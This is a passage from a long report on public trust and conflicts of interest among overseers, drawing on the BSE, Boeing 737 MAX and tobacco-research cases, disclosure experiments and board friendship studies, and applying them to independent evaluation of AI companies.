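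The cattle epidemic was also fading in the same years, and the agency's survey found that concern about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002 (FeedNavigator, *Is food safety less of a worry now?*, 2003). A new organisation may also gain trust just by becoming familiar. *Recuperating from BSE* (Wales, Harvey and Warde, 2006) gives some of the credit to supermarkets. It argues that the reform accompanied retailers' growing control over the supply chain, and that together they gave trust in food a new basis. Shoppers who believed their supermarket checked its beef had less need to rely on ministers' assurances.

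The strongest argument for the agency is that trust in it rose while trust in the government stayed low. At the height of the foot-and-mouth epidemic, a year after the agency opened, Nick Pidgeon surveyed 473 people in Norwich and the Cornish town of Bude. They were three times more likely to trust farmers than ministers to tell the truth about the disease, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers mistrusted on health and science* (2001). MORI's large survey of 2003 still found little trust in what the government said about genetically modified food. A general recovery in trust should have helped ministers too, so the separation probably gave people a body they could trust without trusting ministers. Nobody can say how much of that came from the new mandate and how much from the public meetings and the candour about uncertainty, because the agency introduced them all together.

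The separation was also incomplete in the public's mind. Trust in the agency fell by nine points between late 2022 and mid-2023, when the media were heavily covering government misconduct and trust in government was falling generally. Most people who stopped saying they trusted the agency moved to "neither trust nor distrust", and outright distrust stayed low. The political scandals may have caused the fall, even though the agency was not responsible for them.

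### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe in 2017. The FAA has never had enough engineers to inspect every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees and decides how their careers progress. In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that some of them had known of problems and not told the FAA. It also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of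 those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn were not told that it could now operate in ordinary low-speed flight. They agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

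Delegation explains why the FAA certified something it didn't understand, but not what it did after the first crash. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already sent pilots instructions for handling the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened three months after the estimate.

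Aviation offers an unusually good measure of trust because regulators show it in their actions. When one country certifies an aircraft, others normally accept most of the work without repeating it. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash in March 2019, and the European Union followed a day later. That same day, the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most of the world had already done so. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but the European regulator insisted on its own review and test flights and did not clear it until January 2021. The European regulator also said it would look more closely at Boeing's later models. These regulators had the skill to check the aircraft themselves when they stopped trusting the FAA, while passengers could only refuse to board.

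The case also suggests a limit to the remedy Britain chose after BSE. The FAA, too, once had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote it in 1996, after a crash in Florida drew attention to the conflict. Twenty years later, the FAA still depended on Boeing's staff for much of what it knew about Boeing's aircraft, so the change in its legal duties had not made it independent in practice.

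The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees to inspect aircraft for decades, including the decade before the first MAX crash, when American airlines had an extraordinarily good safety record, so the MAX crashes don't show that delegated inspection can't work. Delegation may work well when the regulator knows enough to ask the right questions and the employees can report a fault without risking their jobs. AI evaluators also depend on companies, in their case for access, but the comparison makes AI oversight look stronger than it is in one respect. The FAA had detailed legal standards for what a safe aircraft is, and no airline could fly the MAX without FAA certification.

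### The tobacco industry's research council

On 4 January 1954, American cigarette companies published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. Researchers had recently produced tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar, and the press had reported the finding. The companies said they believed their products did not harm health. They promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a respected scientist and advised by a board of scientists independent of the industry. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

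For decades the tobacco industry's spokesmen told the public that nobody had proved smoking to cause lung cancer. People inside the industry thought otherwise early on. In 1958 scientists working for British tobacco firms visited American laboratories, companies and research bodies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking causes the disease.

The companies disclosed in the advertisement that they were paying for the research, but they concealed how they used the council, so the usual description of this case as concealed funding is only partly right. The council's advisory board awarded many grants on scientific merit, and much of that work was respectable biology with little bearing on whether cigarettes kill people. But the industry's lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects", often to produce helpful findings or friendly witnesses for court cases.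 A reader who saw the council's name at the end of a paper couldn't tell whether scientists or lawyers had picked the work.

It took more than 40 years, and a court's power to demand documents, to establish what the tobacco industry's research council was for. Journalists and rival scientists had not uncovered its purpose by reading the published research. In 1994 a former paralegal's copies of internal papers from Brown & Williamson reached the press and Stanton Glantz, a university researcher. A lawsuit by Minnesota then forced the companies to hand over tens of millions of pages. A November 1998 settlement with 46 states required the industry to close the council. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public and that the council had been part of the scheme.

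A careful layperson could have reached the right view of smoking sooner. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, published a review in which outside experts concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Someone who followed Goldman's advice and gave less weight to the side that profited from cigarettes would have believed the review. The council succeeded by making the question look open to people who wanted to go on smoking.

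People who distrust AI companies sometimes compare them to cigarette makers, because both have funded much of the research on their own products. The comparison is unfair in that several AI companies publicise the dangers of their models, which tobacco companies never did. But it also understates how hard it is to study AI independently. Doctors could study smokers without the industry's permission, whereas outsiders need an AI company's permission to study a model it hasn't released.

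The exposure of the council also did lasting damage to industry-funded research. Since 2013 the British medical journal *The BMJ* has refused to publish studies funded by tobacco companies. The editors will presumably turn away some sound work, but they decided they could no longer tell it from unsound work.

### What a collection of failures leaves out

Writers return to these episodes because trust broke down in them, which makes the causes look more certain than they are. Suppose 100 regulators have a dual mandate to regulate and promote their industry, 100 only regulate, and ten in each group end in scandal. Someone who studies only the 20 scandals will find a dual mandate in half of them and could tell a convincing story about the harm it did, even though it made no difference. To learn whether a dual mandate matters, she would also need to look at the 180 regulators that had no scandal.

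Correct reassurances are missing for the same reason. Experts have often correctly told a worried public that something was safe, and no inquiry or book followed. A reader who knows mainly about BSE and tobacco could conclude that official reassurance is a warning sign, even though it may usually be true.

The cases are also better evidence of why trust was misplaced than of how much was lost. Slovic's asymmetry principle predicts that trust falls suddenly and recovers slowly, and the BSE case seems to fit. But only Smith's 50 shoppers answered questions both before and after the announcement, and the Food Standards Agency's figures begin four years later. The same gap is developing for AI, because pollsters seldom seem to ask about the American and British institutes by name. If either institute makes a serious mistake, researchers may have little earlier polling with which to measure the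 loss of trust.

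## What experiments find when conflicts of interest are disclosed

When the cigarette companies promised research in 1954, they announced that they would pay for it. Disclosure is still the usual way of dealing with a conflict of interest, and *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, called it the one constant across policies on the subject. It's attractive because the adviser can keep both the job and the outside income, while people who take the advice can allow for the bias.

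In a doctoral dissertation, Cain set out the conditions that must hold for disclosure to work. People must be able to estimate how far the conflict has influenced the adviser, and then correct for it. The disclosure also mustn't cause new harm that they fail to correct. Experiments have found problems with each of these conditions.

### Advice about a jar of coins

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) randomly assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or guessers. The students estimated the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value on a form, which went to a randomly chosen guesser. The guesser saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and wrote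 down an estimate.

Guessers could earn up to $5 for an accurate estimate and got nothing if they were more than $5 off. Some advisers earned money on the same terms, so they had no conflict of interest. The rest earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. For about half of these conflicted advisers, the form carried a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser earned money. All advisers also privately recorded what they thought the jar was worth, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much they exaggerated.

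| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

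Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when guessers didn't know about the conflict, and $7.10 above them when guessers did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more, while the suggestions had risen by $4, so disclosure made their errors larger. Disclosure also seems to have lowered guessers' earnings and raised advisers' earnings, although both changes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

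Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. One is moral licence. An adviser may hold back from misleading someone because it feels wrong, but exaggeration can seem fair once the other person has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the guesser to subtract a few dollars from the suggestion adds a few to compensate. Both lead to inflated advice, so the coin-jar experiment can't show which mattered more. The same researchers examined the two mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

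The experiment was small, with between 21 and 27 people in each role and condition. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so a conflicted adviser's inflated figure was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, and guessers could lose money by discounting it. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated the errors as though each jar were worth what the unconflicted advisers privately thought. Guessers still did worst after disclosure, with an average error of $6.20, compared with $4.52 when they didn't know about the conflict.

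A follow-up experiment with 261 people used local house prices, gave participants much better information and kept the same pairs together for several rounds. According to Cain, knowing about a conflict now led people to discount the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. Disclosure nevertheless had similar effects on the two sides' earnings.

### Why warnings don't cancel bad advice

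People find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it, even if they know it's worthless. Psychologists call this anchoring. Cain and Moore tested whether a warning about someone's motives would help. They asked 112 students questions on subjects such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Before answering, the students saw a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low.

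Some students also learned that the suggested figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others heard that it was random, or got a vague warning like those in companies' small print. The students' answers followed the suggested figures, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. If this carries over to AI, a reader who has seen a company's estimate of how often its safeguards fail may still use it as a starting point, even if they remember who produced it.

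People may also misunderstand how conflicts of interest work. Cain argues that most people picture a corrupt adviser who knows the truth and hides it, but that bias is more often unintentional. Someone who is sure that an evaluator is honest might see no reason to discount the evaluator's report.

### When advisers can be caught

Other experimenters have found that disclosure can reduce bias. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that advisers became less biased when disclosure was combined with a way for investors to punish bad advice. Koch and Schmidt found an improvement when people got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Sah found one when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first, as doctors do.

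Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, and many advisers named a figure outside it, so the feedback exposed them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an investor who decided to punish bad advice always succeeded. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes too many of a sponsor's painkillers may sincerely believe that the patients need them, and it is hard to prove otherwise.

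Cain was defending an experiment Cain had helped run, but the reply does suggest where each set of results applies. Disclosing a conflict should do more good when an AI evaluator makes a prediction that events can prove wrong than when the evaluator judges a model's remaining risks "acceptable".

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) concluded from a coin-jar experiment that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to protect. They also suggested that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. This is less encouraging for AI because commercial auditors compete for the business of AI companies rather than the approval of the people who rely on their reports, so competition might favour more lenient auditors.

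### Trusting advice less and following it more

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a series of experiments Sah ran with Loewenstein and Cain, in which people who learned that an adviser stood to gain often felt less free to ignore the advice.

In one experiment, a man on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut offered more than 250 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. Afterwards they could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average payout below $5. When the man made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less.

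The passengers said they hadn't wanted to imply that the man was biased. The researchers call this reluctance insinuation anxiety. Before he mentioned the bonus, a passenger could turn down the lottery for many reasons, but afterwards a refusal looked like an accusation. Passengers also felt bad about costing him the bonus. The researchers call this the panhandler effect because the disclosure works like a request for money.

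In another experiment, people chose between two dice, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. When advisers had nothing to gain from the choice, 93% of people took the better die. When advisers had a reason to push the worse one, 52% followed the biased advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it.

The researchers then changed who disclosed the conflict. When the adviser disclosed it in person, 84% of people followed the advice, compared with 52% when a third party gave them the same information. People trusted the advice about equally in both cases, so the difference came from the pressure to comply. Letting people change their minds after the adviser had left also cut compliance, from 88% to 50%. Whether disclosure was voluntary or required made little difference.

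The pressure to comply doesn't always outweigh the loss of trust. In another experiment, participants imagined visiting a doctor who recommended a clinical trial. Those told that the doctor would earn a referral fee trusted the doctor about a third of a point less on a five-point scale, and worried more that refusing would look like an accusation. They were about as likely to follow the advice as participants who weren't told about the fee, probably because the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

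Disclosure can increase trust. Sah and colleagues studied more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men that they had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation were both reasonable treatments. Some surgeons admitted to being biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. The two groups of surgeons may have differed in other ways, and the gap was much smaller in a randomised experiment with about 450 men who watched an actor play the surgeon. Of the men who heard the admission, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The men who heard the admission seem to have taken it as a sign of expertise.

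Insinuation anxiety should matter little to someone who reads an AI evaluation at home, because the evaluator will never know whether the reader believed it. It could matter a good deal to an official who meets a company's safety staff every week and must decide whether to question their results. The surgeons' example may be more relevant to ordinary readers, because a statement that an evaluator has done paid work for three leading AI companies discloses a conflict of interest but also reads like a recommendation.

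### How much a conflict costs a research paper

The experiments with jars of coins and ferry lotteries differ greatly from reading a technical report that few readers can check. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) studied a more similar case in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, which examines how conflicts affect trust in published research. They surveyed 1,500 American adults through YouGov and two groups of economists, one made up of leading figures in the profession. Only 18% of the leading economists they contacted and 8% of the others responded.

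Barrios and colleagues asked each participant to read nine short descriptions of study findings, seven in economics and two in science, and rate how much they believed each one. Participants then learned about a conflict of interest, which varied at random, and rated how it changed their trust. All were told that the studies had appeared in highly reputable journals.

On average, a conflict of interest reduced trust by 28%. Trust in the economics studies fell by 34% among the general public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. Trust in the science studies fell by 42% to 44% across all three groups.

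| What people learned about a study | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author took a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company | −37% |
| The author took a $1 million consulting fee from an interested company | −44% |
| The author, who had found that chief executives were underpaid, wanted a seat on a company board | −42% |
| The data were private and came from a company in the industry | −20% |
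| The data were public | +4% |
| The company that supplied the data had a right to review the results before publication | −52% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived that right | +12% |
| The author had already written a book in favour of the same conclusion | −12% |
| The author was a member of a political party and a large donor to it | −17% |

These figures are approximate because people chose from seven phrases, which Barrios and colleagues then converted to percentages. They counted "somewhat" less trust as 20% less and "seriously" less as 50% less. Other values would change every figure in the table, but not the order of the conflicts.

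The size of the payment made little difference. A fee 100 times as large reduced trust by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues see this as a sign that people expect any payment to bias researchers' judgment, but don't think researchers sell their results to whoever pays the most. Another possible explanation is that each person saw only one amount. Someone who reads about a $10,000 fee with nothing to compare it to may notice only that the author took money.

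Control over the results affected trust more than money did. People lost the most trust when a company could review a study before its release. When the company had given up that right, trust rose by 23% among ordinary economists and 19% among leading ones, but by only 3% among the general public, which could be chance. An AI company's promise not to interfere with an evaluator's report might therefore raise specialists' trust but hardly affect anyone else's.

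The loss of trust from political ties averaged 17% but varied widely. Barrios and colleagues described a study of whether access to abortion raises women's lifetime earnings. Trust fell by 32% when a Republican author found no effect, and by 19% when a Democratic author found a positive one. When a Republican author found a positive effect, against the party's usual position, trust didn't fall significantly.

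Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. Trust in a study on financial trading whose author had received a $1 million consulting fee fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among economists who study industries and competition. Trust in a study on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness for a private company fell by 39% among financial economists and by 23% among those who study industries and competition. Neither group was more lenient in both cases, so a general difference in leniency can't explain the results, though each group may have understood its own field's conflicts better. If AI researchers are similar, the people best able to assess an AI evaluator's work may also be the most forgiving of the evaluator's conflicts.

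### Why the loss is 28% and the discount is 39%

Barrios and colleagues also estimated that people value a conflicted paper 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict. This is larger than the 28% loss of trust because it compares the conflicted paper with one known to be free of conflicts. The 28% is measured from readers' trust before they hear about a conflict, which is already lower because they suspect there might be one.

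Suppose readers value a paper at 100 if they know it's free of conflicts and at 61 if they know it's conflicted. If they think 39% of papers are conflicted and don't know whether a particular paper is, they value it at 0.39 × 61 + 0.61 × 100, or about 85. When they learn that it's conflicted, its value falls from 85 to 61, a drop of 28%. It is then worth 39% less than the conflict-free paper.

In general, if *r* is the loss of trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, then

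discount = *r* / [1 − λ(1 − *r*)].

With *r* at 0.28 and λ at 0.39, this gives 0.39. The two values of 0.39 match by coincidence. The second comes from counting conflicts in papers that the *American Economic Review* published between 2019 and 2023.

The discount depends heavily on λ, and critics writing for ProMarket have questioned that part of the calculation. λ should be the share of conflicted papers that readers expect, but Barrios and colleagues used the share they found. Few ordinary Americans can have any idea how many economics papers are conflicted. If readers expected none, the discount would be 28%, the same as the loss of trust. If they expected 65%, the figure in Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter* for a broader definition of conflict, it would be about 53%.

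When readers in the example can't tell which papers are conflicted, they value every paper at 85, so the conflicted author gains 24 points and the independent one loses 15. An independent author could avoid this loss by declaring no conflict, but only if readers believed the declaration. Just 2% of the economists in the survey thought their colleagues generally disclosed conflicts adequately, although 78% thought their own disclosures were adequate.

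### Whether conflicted research deserves the discount

Because a survey of trust can't measure how biased conflicted papers actually are, Barrios and colleagues examined research on quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy large amounts of bonds to support the economy. Every paper with a central bank employee as an author found that the policy had a significant effect on output, compared with half of the independent papers.

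If 500 of 1,000 such claims are true, typical unbiased studies would confirm 400 of the true claims and wrongly confirm 25 of the false ones, so about 94% of their positive findings would be right. If bias turned half of the remaining negative results into positive ones, the studies would confirm 450 true claims and about 262 false ones, and only 63% of their positive findings would be right. A reader who knew that 60% of the papers came from central banks, but not which ones, would start out about 76% confident in a positive finding. On learning that the author worked for a central bank, she should lower her confidence to 63%, a relative fall of about 16%.

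The closest case in the survey was a study by a former expert witness for the US government, which people trusted 14.5% less on average. The match is encouraging but rests on some convenient assumptions. In particular, the calculation treats the independent papers' results as true, and central banks may also employ economists with better data or different methods.

Medicine has much more evidence. Barrios and colleagues combined 53 articles on industry funding and found that, if unfunded studies had a 50% chance of favouring a drug, industry-funded ones would have about a 58% chance. The difference was 6 percentage points for randomised trials and almost 46 for observational studies, in which researchers have more freedom to choose their methods. Discounting all conflicted research by the same amount would therefore discount some studies too much and others far too little. AI evaluations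 also differ in how much freedom evaluators have, so a funder's influence could be small in a test with a fixed procedure and large in an open-ended judgment about risk.

### What reviewers and researchers do in practice

People who say that a conflict of interest lowers their trust don't necessarily act on that distrust. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, tested this at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading medical journal. Between 2014 and 2018, the journal sent out 1,480 papers for peer review by other specialists before publication. For each paper, some reviewers received the authors' disclosures and others didn't.

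The disclosures had no detectable effect on scores. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.74 with disclosures and 2.70 without. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, it was 2.96 with disclosures and 2.85 without, so if anything scores were higher with disclosure. The trial was large enough to make it very unlikely that disclosure meaningfully lowered scores. Yet in a survey afterwards, reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for any they knew about. Most remembered reading the disclosures.

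One reason may be that most of the conflicts were mild. Authors had to declare almost any outside support, and only 22% of the papers with a declared conflict had commercial funding. Government and non-profit grants were just as common. When John and colleagues looked only at the commercially funded papers, they again found no effect, but there were too few papers to rule out a modest one. Another possible reason is that nobody had told the reviewers what to do about a conflict. A reviewer who learns that a drug company paid for a trial could reasonably recommend rejection, study the methods more closely or do nothing.

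Reviewers also had the whole paper, while the people in Barrios and colleagues' survey had little to base their trust on beyond one sentence about a finding, followed by one piece of news about its author. In this respect, most people who hear about an AI safety test are more like the survey respondents than the reviewers.

Researchers seem to penalise conflicted work slightly when they decide what to cite. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, studied more than 17,000 articles in seven medical journals from 1988 to 2008. Articles that disclosed conflicts had over two and a half times as many citations as those that disclosed none. This doesn't mean that readers prefer conflicted work, because drug companies tend to fund successful researchers, who would have many citations anyway.

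Leuz and colleagues studied researchers who first declared a conflict of interest when many journals introduced stricter disclosure rules in about 2001. They tracked citations to articles these researchers had published earlier and compared them with citations to articles by similar researchers who declared nothing. The quality of the earlier articles couldn't have changed, but citations to them fell by up to 7%. The fall was larger for lesser-known researchers than for famous ones.

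The 7% fall is far smaller than the 39% discount, although the figures measure different things. The 7% concerns older articles that didn't disclose a conflict, and a researcher may cite a paper to criticise it. Leuz and colleagues also examined a programme that recommends important studies to family doctors. According to Barrios and colleagues, a disclosed conflict made an article 7% to 16.5% less likely to be chosen. They suspect that some experts were reluctant to offend powerful authors. In the two economics journals they checked, Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between papers with and without conflicts.

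Laws that require disclosure have had mixed results too. Deck and Tracy cite research on a Massachusetts law that appears to have reduced prescriptions for several types of drug. However, prescriptions fell for generic versions as well as branded ones, so doctors weren't simply switching from the sponsors' products to generics. A 2010 federal law made companies report their payments to doctors on a public website, but it had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. Few patients are likely to have influenced this, since only 8% of participants in a study that Sah cites managed to find their own doctor's entry on a website listing such payments.

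### Disclosing values instead of money

An evaluator who has never taken money from an AI company may still be convinced that AI threatens humanity or will cure most diseases. Some philosophers argue that scientists should disclose the values that influenced their work, while others worry that this would make honest scientists look biased. Elliott and colleagues tested whether disclosure has this effect in 2017 and found tentative evidence that it does.

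In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the experiment with 988 American adults. Participants saw a slide from a talk by an invented scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about bisphenol A, a chemical found in many consumer products. Spence concluded either that the chemical harmed people or that it did not. In some versions, Spence also stated that either public health or economic growth should be a top national priority.

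In Hicks and Lobato's study, Spence scored an average of 4.94 on a seven-point scale of trustworthiness after disclosing a value and 5.05 otherwise, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Elliott and colleagues had found signs that people trusted Spence more when they shared the disclosed value, but Hicks and Lobato didn't. This counts slightly against the idea that people trust those who share their values, which Siegrist and colleagues applied to mobile-phone masts. Some evidence suggested that Spence gained trust by professing concern for public health.

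Spence's conclusion affected people's ratings much more than the disclosure did. People rated Spence 5.47 for finding the chemical harmful and 4.48 for finding it harmless. Eiser and White's participants similarly preferred nuclear managers who raised the alarm. An AI institute that mostly reports dangers may therefore seem more trustworthy than one that mostly reports safety, regardless of what they disclose or how good their tests are. However, Hicks and Lobato's sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so a more typical group of Americans might react differently.

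### When disclosure informs people

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how the researchers asked about trust. Barrios and colleagues asked people directly how a disclosure had changed their minds, a question that suggests it should have. Hicks and Lobato, like John and colleagues, compared separate groups of people, who had no earlier answer to revise, and found little or no effect. The large percentages probably reflect how much people think a conflict of interest should affect their trust when their attention is drawn to it.

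Disclosure is most likely to inform people when it comes from someone other than the adviser, when they can decide in private, and when it is specific enough to act on. For example, "The company could review this report before publication" is more useful than "the evaluator receives industry support". Disclosure is more likely to backfire when the adviser delivers it face to face, or when nobody can ever show that the advice was wrong.

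None of these experiments involved AI evaluators. The advisers were students, actors and a man on a ferry, and most of them worked alone, whereas colleagues usually check an evaluator's report before it is published. Participants in the coin-jar experiments also had no strong views on what they were judging, while many people already distrust AI companies. Someone who expects an evaluator to be biased towards a company may learn nothing from a disclosure that confirms it. An experiment on AI would need to vary the conflict of interest in an otherwise identical safety report, and measure both whether readers trusted the report and whether they would use the model. To test for moral licence, researchers would have to check whether evaluators themselves write more favourable reports when they know that readers will be told about their funding.

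### Removing the conflict

Disclosure leaves the adviser's incentive in place, while recusal gives the decision to somebody without that incentive. In the dice experiment, 93% of people took the better die when their adviser had no conflict, and no form of disclosure came close to that rate. Governments have sometimes removed conflicts this way, for instance by making accounting firms separate auditing from consulting.

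Excluding people with conflicts of interest is harder when most of the qualified people have one. According to Leuz and colleagues, *The New England Journal of Medicine* stopped accepting reviews or editorials from authors with relevant financial ties in 1990, and *The Lancet* did so in 2004. Both later relaxed their rules because they struggled to find qualified authors without ties. The US Food and Drug Administration also struggled to find qualified people after it barred doctors with links to drug companies from its advisory committees. The journals and the agency could choose from the whole of medicine, a far larger pool than the people who can test an advanced AI model.

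An organisation that can't replace a conflicted expert can still limit what the expert controls. A company can give up its right to review a study, and an evaluator can publish the test procedure before seeing any results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that authors declare their conflicts and describe any steps they took to keep those conflicts from affecting the work. Readers who know what an evaluator did about a conflict don't have to guess as much about how far to discount the findings.

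## Friendship, family and professional ties between overseers and overseen

Conflict-of-interest rules deal mostly with money, but an overseer may also go easy on a friend. The best measurements of this come from company boards, whose directors must supervise the chief executive on behalf of shareholders. Large American companies have to publish who sits on their boards and what the chief executive earns, so researchers can check whether boards with more of the chief executive's friends pay the chief executive more.

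### Directors with ties to the chief executive

Directors conventionally count as independent if they have no financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) also considered whether directors shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry with the chief executive. Among the large American companies in the Fortune 100 from 1996 to 2005, 87% of boards had a majority of independent directors under the conventional definition, but only 62% did when these social ties were also considered.

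In 2000, the health-care company Cardinal Health had 13 directors, 10 of them independent by the conventional definition. One of the 10 came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job. Only five of the 13 had neither a conventional nor a social tie.

Chief executives earned $3.3 million a year less on average when their boards passed both the conventional and the social tests of independence, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Passing only the conventional test made no significant difference. When directors had social ties to the chief executive, the executive's pay and job also depended less on the company's performance. The extra pay tended to precede worse operating results, which we wouldn't expect if the reason for it were that complex companies need both an expensive chief executive and a friendly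 board.

A shared university is only a rough sign of friendship, since two graduates may never have met. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Hwang and Kim found that boards gained more socially connected directors the longer a chief executive stayed, so a powerful chief executive may have secured both the friends and the money. In *External Networking*, Fracassi and Tate addressed this by studying boards that changed because a director died or retired. They found that ties between directors and chief executives lowered a company's value, and that companies with more such ties made worse acquisitions.

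### Whether disclosing a friendship helps

In *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014) asked 56 experienced company directors to imagine sitting on the board of a biotechnology firm. The researchers told about a third of them that they had no personal connection with the chief executive, and the rest that they were the chief executive's friends. Half of those told they were friends also read that they had disclosed the friendship to the board, management and shareholders.

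Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial* gives results for an imaginary firm heading for earnings of about $800 million, $5 million less than analysts expected. The chief executive would receive a bonus worth 30% of base pay if earnings reached $810 million. The only place left to save money was the $40 million research budget, and every $1 million cut from it added one percentage point to the risk of losing ground to competitors. A $5 million cut would satisfy the analysts, but the bonus required a $10 million cut.

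| What directors imagined | Average cut to research | Share willing to cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| No friendship | $3.53 million | 6% |
| Friendship, not disclosed | $5.83 million | 28% |
| Friendship, disclosed | $9.71 million | 62% |

Friendship with the CEO made directors more willing to sacrifice research for the CEO's bonus, and disclosing the friendship made them more willing still. The researchers thought disclosure gave directors a sense of moral licence, according to Harvard Business Review's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014). Cain and colleagues had proposed the same explanation for advisers who exaggerated the value of coin jars.

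The percentages fit groups of only 17, 18 and 21 people, so the 6% is one director and the 62% is thirteen. A friendship imagined for a few minutes is also a poor substitute for a real one of ten years. But the directors were doing a familiar job, which makes the experiment more realistic than one in which students guess the value of coins.

In a second experiment, with MBA students, shareholders were more likely to agree with the cuts when they knew about the friendship. This is the opposite of how disclosure is meant to work, which is by making the audience more suspicious. The directors also became more lenient.

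In a later experiment, Norman and Rose (2020, *Director Friendships With The CEO*) found the opposite among directors of non-profit organisations who had no corporate experience. These directors did less to help a chief executive who was a friend, and disclosure didn't make them more lenient. Non-profit directors who had also sat on company boards behaved like the corporate directors. Many of the bodies that fund or evaluate AI safety work are non-profits, but they often recruit from companies, so it isn't obvious which result fits them.

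### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker that funded work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. The grant began a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, through which it hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety.

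Karnofsky, who would be overseeing OpenAI, lived in the same house as two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties near the end of its published explanation, where it also disclosed that both researchers were its technical advisers.

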